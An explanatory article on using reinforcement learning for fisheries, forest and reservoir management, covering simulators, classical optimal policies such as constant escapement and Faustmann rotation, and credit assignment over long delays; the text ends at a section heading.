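# Reinforcement learning for fisheries, forests and water, where results take decades to appear

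## How managing a fish stock, a forest or a reservoir becomes a learning problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of computer methods that improve a decision rule by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Researchers have applied it to fisheries, forests and water supplies, where managers repeatedly face the same kind of decision and may wait decades for the full result. They do almost all of this work in simulators because a real fish stock or river responds too slowly, and mistakes could do too much damage, for an algorithm to learn there by trial and error.

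### Three decisions in one vocabulary

The Canadian province of Alberta manages walleye, a freshwater fish, in about 30 lakes through a special harvest licence. Managers set the year's catch limit from autumn gill-net surveys, as Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues describe in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings* (2024).

Foresters wait longer to see the results of their decisions. In 1664 the English writer John Evelyn recorded that royal commissioners in Germany and France divided their woods into eighty parts and felled one part a year. *Planning horizons and end conditions for sustained yield studies* (Vanclay, 2014) uses this scheme as an idealised case of a sustained harvest. If a forester thins one of these stands at age 30, removing some trees to give the rest light and room, the thinning itself earns little. It mainly affects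 the size of the trees that somebody else fells 50 years later, when the stand reaches age 80.

The operator of Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River, decides every month how much water to release. At the end of September 2026, Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam, held 5.16 million acre-feet of water, 22 percent of its live capacity (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The operator planned to release 401,000 acre-feet in October, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam* (2026).

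Mathematicians model a repeated decision of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its *state* describes the system at one moment, such as the number of walleye in each age class, the density and ages of the trees, or the amount of water in the lake. An *action* is whatever the manager can choose at that moment. *BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulator of northern forests in which each year's action is to add or remove up to 100 stems per hectare and set a target share of conifers.

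*Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. For Lake Powell, the uncertainty comes mostly from the weather. The October forecast for the following year's inflow had a median of 7.80 million acre-feet, with a 10% chance of less than 4.07 million and a 10% chance of more than 15.10 million.

A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and choosing it means deciding what the resource is for. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tried three rewards for walleye. The first was the weight of the catch. The second raised that weight to the power 0.6, so that a catch spread evenly over two years scores higher than the same total caught in one. The third counted only fish older than ten, which trophy anglers want.

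A *policy* is a rule that maps what the manager observes to an action. An RL algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward, which Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, define in a form equivalent to

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, E is an average over chance events, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward's weight once for every step it lies in the future. (At γ = 1 nothing shrinks, and the walleye study simply adds up the rewards.) The length of a step matters a great deal here. A yearly factor of 0.97 leaves timber sold in 50 years with about 22 percent of its weight. A factor of 0.99 looks more patient, but in a model with monthly steps it leaves a reward 50 years away with about 0.2 percent.

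An MDP also assumes that the present state is enough to predict the next one, without any history. That may hold for the full state, but managers rarely see the full state. Many small walleye can weigh as much as a few large ones, so total weight alone doesn't distinguish the two. In the walleye study, the model tracks 20 age classes, but the simulated manager sees only the total weight and, in some runs, the mean weight, each with a random error of about 10 percent. An MDP that the manager sees only through incomplete or noisy measurements is called a partially observed MDP (POMDP). Old measurements remain useful in a POMDP. For example, a dip in mean weight three years ago suggests a large young generation that will soon be big enough to catch.

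### How an algorithm improves a policy

During training, the simulator supplies an observation, the policy picks an action, and the simulator returns a reward and the next observation. This repeats until a complete run, or *episode*, ends and the next one begins. The main families of algorithms differ in what they adjust during this process.

Q-learning, the best-known form of value learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each step it adds the reward just received to γ times the best estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Suppose the estimate for a moderate catch from a small stock is 10, the catch brings a reward of 4, the best estimate for the next state is 8, and γ is 0.95. The sum is 4 + 0.95 × 8 = 11.6, so an algorithm that corrects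 a tenth of the error raises the estimate to 10.16. The policy is then to take the action with the highest estimate. A table can hold these estimates for a few hundred states, but 20 age classes of fish produce too many states, so a neural network has to replace the table. Using a neural network in this way is called deep RL.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy usually gives each action a probability, and after a batch of episodes the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make actions that did better than expected more likely. Luck can mislead these updates, as when a run of wet years makes a reckless release of water look wise. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages large changes in response to any one batch. It takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, commonly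 0.8 to 1.2. Dsouza and colleagues use PPO as one of their baselines, with separate parts of the network for planting and for everything else.

Many current algorithms combine the two approaches, using one network to estimate values and another to choose actions. *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024) tested four of these on Folsom Reservoir in California, where a release can be any amount rather than one from a short list.

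Direct policy search scores a rule on whole simulated trajectories rather than single steps. The analyst writes a rule with a few adjustable parameters, simulates it under many settings, and keeps the settings that score best. For reservoirs, *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) describes a cycle of sampling parameters at random, combining the best sets and dropping the worst. With several objectives, the search produces a collection of rules, none of which beats another on every objective.

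In fisheries, a natural candidate for such a search is the *harvest control rule*, a formula agreed in advance that turns an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit or a fishing rate. The precautionary rule that the Canadian government recommends needs only three numbers: a stock size below which fishing stops, a larger one above which the fishing rate levels off, and the rate at that level. Between the two stock sizes, the rate rises in a straight line. For some simple models with known dynamics, mathematicians can derive the best rule without a search.

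### Why the training happens in a simulator

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues say that training a deep RL policy takes thousands to millions of steps. A fishery provides one step a year. Their example, the Argentine hake assessments from 1986 to 2014, has 29 observations. Monthly releases from Glen Canyon Dam since 1963 provide about 760. An algorithm that needed a million yearly steps would take a million years to train on a real fishery, and its bad early decisions would affect live fish.

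Offline RL partly avoids this problem because it learns from recorded data without further interaction with the system. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* that hospitals often have decades of suitable records, but that such data are less common for environmental systems. Records also cover only the actions managers took, so if nobody ever closed the fishery, the data contain no example of what a closure does.

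Fisheries scientists were already using simulators to test management procedures, a practice called *management strategy evaluation* (MSE). A management procedure is the agreed combination of data, estimation method and harvest control rule. MSE runs each procedure in closed loop against a set of simulated fisheries, called operating models, so that each simulated catch changes the stock that the next simulated survey samples. A joint request on mackerel to the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), for instance, calls for simulations that show, for each candidate rule, the median catch in each of the first ten years and the chance that the spawning stock stays above its limits. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out that MSE can only rank the rules that someone has thought to include. RL generates its own candidates but depends just as heavily on the simulator.

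### Three delays

In these fields, "delayed feedback" covers at least three difficulties, and a simulator reduces only one of them, though writers often treat them as a single difficulty.

The *reward delay* is the time between an action and its payoff. For walleye it is around five years. In the Alberta model, fish are half as vulnerable to harvest at age five as when full-grown, and about half are mature at six. The delay is decades for timber but can be months for a reservoir. The Bureau of Reclamation planned to hold back 598,000 acre-feet in Lake Powell between December 2025 and April 2026 and release the same amount later in the water year, according to the *December 2025 24-Month Study* (2025). Large reservoirs also carry water from one year to the next, so a large release can cause a shortage several years later. Aquifers can be slower still, and water levels in a large one may take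 decades or centuries to settle after a change in pumping.

A simulator may compute eighty years of tree growth in seconds, which shortens the wait for a reward. The algorithm still has to work out which of the many earlier actions led to that reward. This problem, called *credit assignment*, gets harder as the number of steps grows.

Compression also lets analysts choose almost any planning horizon, and their choices vary widely. The mackerel request covers ten years. Vanclay cites a finding that 15 years is the furthest realistic horizon for most foresters, yet yield forecasts commonly span 60 to 100 years and some tropical studies run to 400 or 500. The walleye episodes last 1,000 years, enough for about 25 of the rare bumper generations on which the stock depends. A timber simulation that stops at year 60 rewards a policy for felling everything just before the end, unless the analyst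 also scores the forest left standing. Vanclay argues that this end condition matters more than the length of the horizon.

The *evidence delay* is the time before the real system shows whether the simulator was right. More computing does not shorten it. *Simulator misspecification* is any difference between the simulator's dynamics and the real ones, in parameters or in structure. Only *ground truth*, evidence from the real system about a policy's effects, can show how much that difference matters. An error in a forecast of next year's inflow can be found a year later, but other errors can go unnoticed for much longer. The walleye model, for example, assumes a bumper generation about once in 40 years. Even if that figure is exactly right, there is a 60 percent chance that 20 years of surveys will contain none, so their absence is little evidence that the model is wrong.

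A drift in a long-run average is hard to detect when yearly values vary widely. Yearly inflow to Lake Powell, for example, ranged from 2.64 to 15.97 million acre-feet between 2000 and 2025. The Bureau of Reclamation compares each year's inflow with a 30-year average. When it moved that reference period forward by a decade in October 2022, the average dropped by 1.20 million acre-feet.

Managers then have to act on what they have learned, and the time this takes is the *response delay*. It differs from the time a rule takes to react to a change in the stock. ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 576,958 tonnes for 2025 in *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14* (2024), then 174,357 tonnes for 2026 in the 2025 edition. The advice for 2027 rose to just under 352,000 tonnes, according to *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026). *Kvoteråd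 for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, put the stock only just above its critical limit and noted how strongly this affected the advice. Such jumps are expected when advice depends on which side of a threshold the estimate falls. The advice changed quickly with the estimated state of the stock, and nobody had to conclude that the method behind it was mistaken.

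Changing the rules can take far longer. Storage in the Colorado basin fell from 94 percent of capacity at the start of the 2000 water year to 31 percent at the start of the 2027 water year. The 2007 operating rules were amended in 2024 and replaced in August 2026, a few weeks after Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead hit record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The new rules consist of guidelines for two years and a ten-year framework for writing later ones. Even so, the preface to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) describes the arrangements for adapting to new conditions as collapsed, with the courts taking over from negotiation between the states.

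*Adaptive management* tries to shorten both the evidence delay and the response delay by managing so that decisions and monitoring also reduce uncertainty about how the system works. In the passive form, managers choose the action that looks best and learn from the results, while in the active form they choose some actions partly for what they can learn from them. The United States Fish and Wildlife Service has used the passive form to regulate duck hunting since 1995, refining its population models as monitoring data come in. Chapman and colleagues note that climate change is now straining those models.

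### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish which policy is best under stated assumptions and how much data any method would need to find it, but not whether a given lake or forest meets those assumptions. Simulation experiments test whether an algorithm finds a good policy in a particular simulator, ideally one where the best policy is known or where the algorithm can be compared with a strong conventional rule. Good results in a simulator are evidence that the algorithm would manage a real fishery well only to the extent that the simulator resembles that fishery.

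Researchers can test how much a finished policy depends on its training simulator by running it in a different model or comparing its choices with recorded data. These tests matter because, as Chapman and colleagues warn, policies that RL learns in a single environment rarely carry over to even slightly different ones. However, the second model may share the first one's mistakes, and recorded data cannot show how the stock would have responded to a quota that nobody set.

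Field experiments deliberately change the real system and measure what happens, so they can show cause and effect, but they are few and short compared with the life of a tree. The record of management rules used in practice covers the longest periods and includes much that simulators tend to leave out, such as politics and people who ignore the rules. It is also the hardest evidence to interpret, because weather, markets and technology changed along with the policy. Any rule used for several decades is older than deep RL, so the record's lessons for learned policies come only from rules that people designed by other means.

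## Theory when the dynamics are known: escapement, rotation and release rules

For a few simple models of fisheries, forests and reservoirs, mathematicians worked out the best policy long before deep RL existed, and their solutions now serve as benchmarks. No algorithm can beat such a solution in a simulator that meets its assumptions, and one that falls well short has not been trained properly. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) ran this check on a model fishery with one species, and its algorithm recovered the known best rule. An algorithm can do better than the classical rule only where at least one of the rule's assumptions fails.

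### How many fish to leave

Suppose that a manager counts a stock each year and then sets the catch, and that the remaining fish breed. Biologists call the amount left after fishing the *escapement*. Write S for the escapement and f(S) for the stock it produces a year later. If fish sell at a constant price and cost nothing to catch, the reward is simply the catch. From a starting stock x₀, the discounted total is

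(x₀ − S₀) + γ(f(S₀) − S₁) + γ²(f(S₁) − S₂) + …

Each year's escapement appears twice, first as fish that nobody caught and then as the source of next year's stock. Putting the two appearances together gives

x₀ + [γf(S₀) − S₀] + γ[γf(S₁) − S₁] + …

Every bracket now contains a single year's escapement, so the manager can maximise each one separately. If growth slows as the stock gets larger, the maximum lies where

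f′(S) = 1/γ

The best amount of stock to leave unharvested is the same every year. The best policy is therefore *constant escapement*, in which the manager harvests everything above that amount and closes the fishery while the stock is below it.

Under this condition, the manager leaves fish in the water as long as the last tonne left there grows faster than the interest rate, which is about 3.1 percent for a discount factor of 0.97.

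Biologists often use the growth function f(S) = S + rS(1 − S/K), where r is the growth rate of a very small stock and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which growth stops. Its slope is 1 + r − 2rS/K, so the best escapement is

S = (K/2) × [1 − (1/γ − 1)/r]

With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.97, S is about 0.47K, just under K/2, the size at which the stock adds the most tonnes a year. If K is 1,000 tonnes, the manager leaves 469 tonnes and catches 124.5 tonnes a year, almost the sustainable maximum of 125.

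For a slow-growing stock with r = 0.05, the target falls to about 0.19K, or 191 tonnes, and the yearly catch is 7.7 tonnes, although the stock could supply 12.5. The lower target is still more profitable because fishing the stock down from 500 to 191 tonnes brings in 309 tonnes at once. The interest on that sum is worth 9.6 tonnes a year, twice the 4.8 tonnes of yearly catch that the manager gives up. When r falls below about 0.031, the formula gives no positive target, and the most profitable policy is to fish the stock out.

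Clark's *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) is the classic source for the result that extinction can be the most profitable policy when the interest rate exceeds the stock's growth potential. The result assumes that the last fish are as cheap to catch as the first and that the reward is proportional to the catch. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the second assumption and found that, even at such interest rates, extinction is the best policy only when the initial stock is small.

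### Random growth and Reed's theorem

Real stocks have good and bad years. Suppose next year's stock is Z × f(S), where Z is a random shock that averages 1 and is independent from year to year. The catch now varies with the shocks, but the expected value of each bracket is still γf(S) − S, so the best amount to leave does not change. Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, proved this under more general conditions.

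A policy that takes a fixed share of the stock each year lacks this property. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* (2019) proves that, when growth slows with stock size, randomness strictly lowers the long-run yield of any such policy.

Reed's theorem requires the target to be self-sustaining, meaning that the stock must return to at least the target even in the worst possible year. For the stock with r = 0.5, this holds if the worst shock cuts the next year's stock by no more than about 21 percent. For the stock with r = 0.05, the limit is about 4 percent, which ordinary weather variation could easily exceed.

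Noise can change the best threshold when this condition fails. *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) models a population that fluctuates continuously, so chance can always push it below the threshold. In this model, greater volatility raises the stock size at which harvesting should begin. Heavier discounting still lowers this threshold, as in the simple formula.

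The rule can still hold when costs rise as fish become scarce. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) restates the condition that such costs must meet, which is that leaving more fish always increases future profit, but by less and less as the stock grows. A fixed cost for each fishing season is more disruptive because it can make it more profitable to fish rarely and heavily. *Playing games against nature* (2012) derives a policy of this kind for Pacific halibut, with periodic closures. In its model, revenue was about 35 percent higher than under the traditional policy of taking a constant proportion of the stock.

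The derivation also fails when the reward favors steady catches. One reward tried for walleye was the catch raised to the power 0.6. With a reward like this, the total no longer splits into separate brackets, and constant escapement is generally not the best policy.

Age structure matters because fishers may catch young fish before they breed. Holden and Conrad (2015), in *Optimal escapement in stage-structured fisheries with environmental stochasticity*, studied a model with juveniles, immature fish and adults. Reed's result still held when fishers took only adults, but randomness changed the best escapement when they took only immature fish. With the logistic growth used above, the best escapement of immature fish was divided by 1 + the variance of the noise, so noise with a standard deviation of 30 percent would lower it by about 8 percent. With other growth functions, randomness could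 raise it. In a model that tracks size continuously, the best rule may depend on fish length instead of total stock. *Size-Selective Threshold Harvesting under Nonlocal Crowding and Exogenous Recruitment* (2026) derives a length threshold, 66.45 centimetres in its calibration, but establishes only necessary conditions for the best policy.

### When the manager cannot count the fish

Reed's model assumes that the manager knows the exact size of the stock before setting the catch, which no real manager does. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2018) gives an example in which four yearly surveys estimate a stock at 51, 54, 49 and 51 percent of carrying capacity, and the fifth estimates it at 75 percent. With a target of 50 percent, constant escapement raises the catch from 1 to 25 percent of carrying capacity in a single year, even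 though the fifth estimate is probably too high.

Sethi, Costello and colleagues (2004), in *Fishery Management Under Multiple Uncertainty*, calculated how such errors affect earnings and extinction risk. Their stock had r = 1, and with 5 percent interest the formula gives a target of 47.5 percent of carrying capacity. They added random errors to growth, to the survey and to how fishers carried out the quota. When each error was at most 10 percent, constant escapement did as well as the best policy. When each error could reach 50 percent, the best constant-escapement rule earned 306 over 50 simulated years and drove the stock extinct in 57 percent of cases. The best rule based on the latest survey earned 433, with an extinction risk that rounded to zero.

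With large survey errors alone, that better rule opened the fishery at a measured stock of about 30 percent of capacity, well below 47.5 percent, and left more fish unharvested as the measurement rose. It was less cautious than constant escapement at low measurements, which seems to imply that poor data justify fishing a depleted stock.

Memarzadeh and Boettiger reject that implication. The manager in Sethi and colleagues' model uses only the newest survey, a simplification they acknowledge. Memarzadeh and Boettiger solved the problem as a POMDP, in which the manager combines all past surveys into a belief about the stock. Earlier surveys must then have pointed to a much larger stock for a low reading to justify a larger catch than constant escapement would allow.

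They compared the policies in 100 simulated runs with random growth. When survey errors had a standard deviation of 15 percent, constant escapement earned less than a cautious fixed fishing rate, and the stock went extinct in many runs. The POMDP policy earned about as much as constant escapement did with perfect surveys. It also did well when the manager assumed 15 percent error but the surveys were exact, so overestimating the error reduced earnings only slightly. This is a strong argument for giving a learned policy past measurements as well as the current one.

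### When to fell a stand

Foresters face a question about timing. Trees keep growing, but felling them earns money now and frees the land for a new crop. In 1849 the German forester Martin Faustmann proposed valuing bare land by the income from an endless series of identical rotations, where a rotation is the time from planting to felling. If V(T) is the volume of timber at age T, p its price, c the planting cost and δ the interest rate, the land is worth

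L(T) = (pV(T) − c)/(e^(δT) − 1) − c

The last term is the cost of the first planting. After that, the owner receives pV(T) − c every T years, and dividing this amount by e^(δT) − 1 gives the total discounted value of the payments. *Faustmann Rotation and population dynamics* (Loisel, 2013) states the formula without the first planting cost, which does not affect the best rotation.

Take a stand whose volume at age T is 500(1 − e^(−0.03T))³ cubic metres per hectare, with a price of 50 per cubic metre and a planting cost of 1,000 per hectare. The best rotation depends heavily on the interest rate:

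| Interest rate | Best rotation (years) | Timber at felling (m³ per hectare) | Value of bare land (per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 259 | 15,621 |
| 3% | 41 | 175 | 2,247 |
| 5% | 34 | 128 | 238 |

At 3 percent interest, the standing timber gains about 330 in value during the forty-first year. Felling it would earn about 263 a year in interest on the sale and 67 on the value of the land. That also totals about 330, so waiting longer loses money. A forester who wanted the most timber per year, ignoring interest and costs, would wait until about age 63.

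The risk of fire or storm shortens the best rotation in the same way as interest. Loisel's analysis implies that if disasters strike at random and destroy the whole stand, the owner should add the yearly rate of disasters to the interest rate when choosing T. With 3 percent interest and a total loss expected once in 50 years, the best rotation for this stand is again 34 years. Salvaged timber and clearing costs complicate the calculation.

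Faustmann's formula gives one harvest age for every rotation because it assumes that conditions stay the same. *Optimal forest rotation age under efficient climate change mitigation* (2015) adds payments for stored carbon at a price that rises over time. The value of later rotations then depends on when the first one ends, so the owner cannot calculate one age and use it for every rotation.

When prices or growth are random, the forest owner decides repeatedly whether to fell instead of felling at a fixed age. Ludkovski (2022) models this choice in *Regression Monte Carlo for Impulse Control*. At each step, the owner compares the expected value of waiting with the value of felling and starting again, and chooses the larger. Q-learning makes the same comparison between actions.

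Thinning is harder to solve. Loisel proves that if crowding doesn't affect how fast each tree grows, and a mild condition holds, the best plan is either to thin late at the maximum rate or not to thin at all. When crowding strongly slows growth, which is the usual reason for thinning, Loisel has to use simulation.

### How much water to release

Reservoir managers weigh the use of water today against its possible use later. Richard Bellman's method of *dynamic programming* solves such problems by working backwards from the final step. With random inflows it becomes stochastic dynamic programming. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) describes the usual set-up, in which the state consists of the stored volume s and the current inflow q. In the notation used here, the Bellman equation for month t is

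Vₜ(s, q) = max over r of { B(r) + γE[Vₜ₊₁(s + q − e − r, q′)] }

Here r is the release, B(r) its immediate benefit, e the loss to evaporation and q′ the next month's inflow. Vₜ(s, q) is the most the manager can expect to earn from month t onwards. The water left for the next month is s + q − e − r.

For example, suppose a reservoir holds three units of water with two seasons to go. In each season, the first unit released is worth 10, the second 6, the third 2 and any further units nothing. Next season will bring either no inflow or two units, with equal probability. One unit held back will be worth 10 in a dry season and 2 in a wet one, or 6 on average. A second unit held back would be worth 6 in a dry season and nothing in a wet one, or 3 on average. The manager should release two units and keep one, because the second unit is worth 6 now and only 3 on average later, while the third is worth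 2 now and 6 on average later.

Engineers call this expected future benefit of one more unit the *value of stored water*. It is the slope of V with respect to storage, and *Reservoir optimization and Machine Learning methods* (2021) explains that it normally falls as the reservoir fills. The best policy releases water until the next unit is worth as much downstream as it is in the reservoir, after discounting.

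Discounting has little effect on seasonal water storage. A yearly discount factor of 0.97 lowers the value of water by about 1.5 percent if it is held for six months, and by about 26 percent if it is stored for ten years against drought.

Dynamic programming is difficult because there are so many states. Suppose the analyst divides each reservoir's storage into 100 levels and its inflow into 10 classes, and considers 20 possible releases from each. For every state and every combination of releases, the computer must average over all combinations of next month's inflows.

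| Reservoirs | States | Calculations for one month | Time at a billion calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.0002 seconds |
| 2 | 1 million | 40 billion | 40 seconds |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | About 51,000 years |

Bellman called this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*. Using more information to choose releases makes it worse. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi point out that data on rainfall or snowpack can improve releases, but that dynamic programming can use the data only if the analyst models each variable and adds it to the state.

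Countries with many dams generally use stochastic dual dynamic programming (SDDP) instead. This method replaces the grid with a set of flat surfaces that approximate V, which works because V is concave in storage. *Stochastic decomposition applied to large-scale hydro valleys management* (2017) stresses that both SDDP and ordinary dynamic programming need random shocks that are independent over time. Multi-year droughts violate this assumption unless the state includes a variable that tracks them, such as recent inflow.

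Deep RL also avoids the grid and does not need V to have a particular shape, but it loses the guarantee of finding the best policy. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues acknowledge in *Pretty Darn Good Control* that analysts can generally judge such a policy only by comparing it with alternatives.

### What these solutions take for granted

All of these methods assume the model is correct. If r is estimated at 0.5, the escapement formula gives a target of 0.47K, even if the true value is 0.05 and the right target is 0.19K. Faustmann's formula applies one growth curve to every future rotation, and the Bellman equation uses the analyst's inflow probabilities as if they were correct.

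Models that include randomness still assume that the manager knows the dynamics. In Reed's model, the manager cannot predict next year's shock but knows its probability distribution exactly. In Memarzadeh and Boettiger's simulations, the managers know the growth model without error.

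## Theory of delayed reward: assigning credit across decades

Delay adds little difficulty for dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step. RL algorithms run the simulator forwards, so they have to assign credit to earlier actions even if the simulator models the forest perfectly.

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish delayed effects, such as those of early thinning, from weak ones. Releasing water from a reservoir during a huge flood may have a weak effect because the reservoir will spill whatever the operator does. Some delayed rewards depend on later decisions. Thinning may add nothing to the final harvest if somebody fells the stand at age 35, so an algorithm that hasn't yet learned when to fell will undervalue thinning.

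### Passing value back one step at a time

Q-learning is a form of *temporal-difference* (TD) learning, which corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next step. Suppose a stand earns nothing until it is felled, after 60 yearly decisions, and all estimates start at zero. The first simulated rotation changes only the estimate for the last decision. The second also changes the estimate for the decision before it, so the first decision gets no credit until the sixtieth rotation.

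That credit is tiny when it arrives. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the estimate for a decision i steps before the last first changes by α^(i+1) times the reward, where α is the share of the error that each update corrects. If α is 0.1, a decision only five steps before the last first gains a millionth of the reward. Later rotations add more, but even in the easiest case, where every rotation passes through the same states, the estimate for the first decision takes about 600 rotations, or 36,000 simulated years, to reach half the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay when chance sends each run along a different path.

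Until the credit arrives, the early estimates are systematically too low. Statisticians call a systematic error of this kind *bias*.

Small errors also add up. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a run without randomness, the error in an estimate is exactly the sum of all the one-step errors from that step to the end. If those errors are independent and typically 1 unit in size, they add up to about √60, or 7.7 units, over 60 yearly steps, which could hide the effect of a thinning worth 5 units. With monthly steps and the same error per step, the total is about 27 units. Errors that all have the same sign add up much faster, to 60 units over 60 steps.

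A low training error is therefore weak evidence that the long-run values are right. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this on a "combination lock", a row of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared one-step Q-learning with a version that looks 64 steps ahead. The two had similar training errors, but the one-step version had much larger errors in its values, and its performance fell faster as the row got longer. Larger networks and other settings helped little or not at all.

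More data did not solve the problem either. Park and colleagues trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robots, and no method solved all four test tasks.

### Learning from whole rotations

An algorithm can avoid this bias by waiting until the end of a run and using the total reward that actually followed each action. This is called a *Monte Carlo return*. It doesn't depend on any other estimate, but it includes every random event between the action and the end of the run. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write its variance as

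V(s, a) = Var(r) + γ²{Var[q(s′, a′)] + E[V(s′, a′)]}

Here q is the true expected return, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The first term is the variance from the immediate reward, the second is the variance from which next state and action occur, and the third is all the variance after that. TD learning removes the third term by replacing the rest of the run with a fixed estimate.

For example, suppose an early thinning adds 5 units to a payoff 60 years later, while weather and prices make each year's income vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. Summed over the 60-year rotation, this noise has a standard deviation of 2 × √60, or about 15.5, which is about three times the effect of the thinning.

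An analyst could measure the effect by simulating n rotations with the thinning and n without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2 × 240/n), where 240 is the variance of the summed noise. The 5-unit effect equals two standard errors when n is about 77, which requires about 4,600 simulated years for each action.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that RL researchers can generate millions of trajectories on a computer at negligible cost, so computing time limits them more than data does. A forester with one stand would need 4,600 years to test each treatment. Planting 77 stands at once would reduce this to 60 years, but the stands would share much of their weather and all of their timber prices, so their results would not be independent.

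Even with 77 rotations, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Reaching two standard errors four times out of five takes roughly twice as many rotations. The example also tests only one decision, whereas an algorithm that experiments with all 60 at once adds further noise to every total.

*Multi-step* returns are a compromise. They use the actual rewards for the next n steps and an estimate for everything after that. Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start of a run of H steps as

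(H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

L is the average squared training error, and A measures how much worse the recorded actions were than those the current policy would choose. Looking further ahead reduces the first term but increases the second. If an old run contains a good thinning followed by a premature felling, a long look-ahead lowers the estimated value of the thinning because of the later mistake.

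Xu and colleagues' method extends its look-ahead beyond a recorded action only if that action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives. It beat fixed look-aheads on their long robot tasks, although most of its targets still covered only one or a few steps.

### Giving both stands the same weather

A simulator also allows a comparison that no forest does. It can grow the same stand twice under the same weather, once with the thinning and once without. This technique is called *common random numbers*. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over M pairs of runs as

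(1/M) × [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀)]

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the action. The more closely the two runs move together, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, the thinning example needs 8 pairs instead of 77. If the noise were identical in both runs, a single pair would show the 5 units exactly. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, report savings of more than tenfold in some of their applications.

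Programmers usually try to get this benefit by starting both runs from the same random seed, but Buffalo and colleagues show why this often fails. A seed fixes the order of the random numbers but not what the program uses each one for. Suppose a forest simulator draws one number per tree each year to decide whether the tree dies. The thinned stand has fewer trees, so it uses fewer numbers, and from then on the two stands get different storms. They instead calculate each number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "storm, year 12", so that removing a tree cannot change the weather.

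### Discounting and the length of a step

As a rule of thumb, an algorithm with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, according to *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019). This is its *effective horizon*. Its length in years depends on the step:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a distant reward | Equivalent yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
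| 0.97 a year | 33 years | 22% after 50 years | 3.1% |
| 0.99 a month | 8 years | 9% after 20 years | 12.8% |
| 0.99 a day | 100 days | under 3% after 1 year | about 3,800% |

An analyst who shortens the time step should move the discount factor closer to 1. To match 0.97 a year, the factor must be about 0.9975 a month or 0.99992 a day. This keeps the horizon at 33 years, but the algorithm must assign credit across about 400 monthly steps or 12,000 daily ones.

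A discount factor sets how much a reward in 50 years counts compared with one today, which is a value judgement that owners or governments should make. A factor below 1 also makes training easier by limiting how far errors can accumulate. Xu and colleagues put that limit at about the effective horizon. An analyst may therefore choose a low factor just to stabilise training and unintentionally change the policy's goal.

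Suppose the thinning costs 0.5 units now. At the owner's discount factor of 0.97, the 5 units in 60 years are worth 0.80 today, so thinning is worthwhile. At a training factor of 0.95, they are worth only 0.23, and the best policy is not to thin. The algorithm would have found the right policy for a much less patient owner. One safeguard is to score finished policies with the owner's factor, whatever factor was used in training.

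Discounting can also make a late effect harder to detect. In the thinning example, a discount factor of 0.97 cuts the effect from 5 to 0.80 but the total noise only from 15.5 to 7.9, because much of the noise comes early and is discounted less. Without common random numbers, the comparison then needs about 770 rotations per action instead of 77.

### Moving the credit closer to the action

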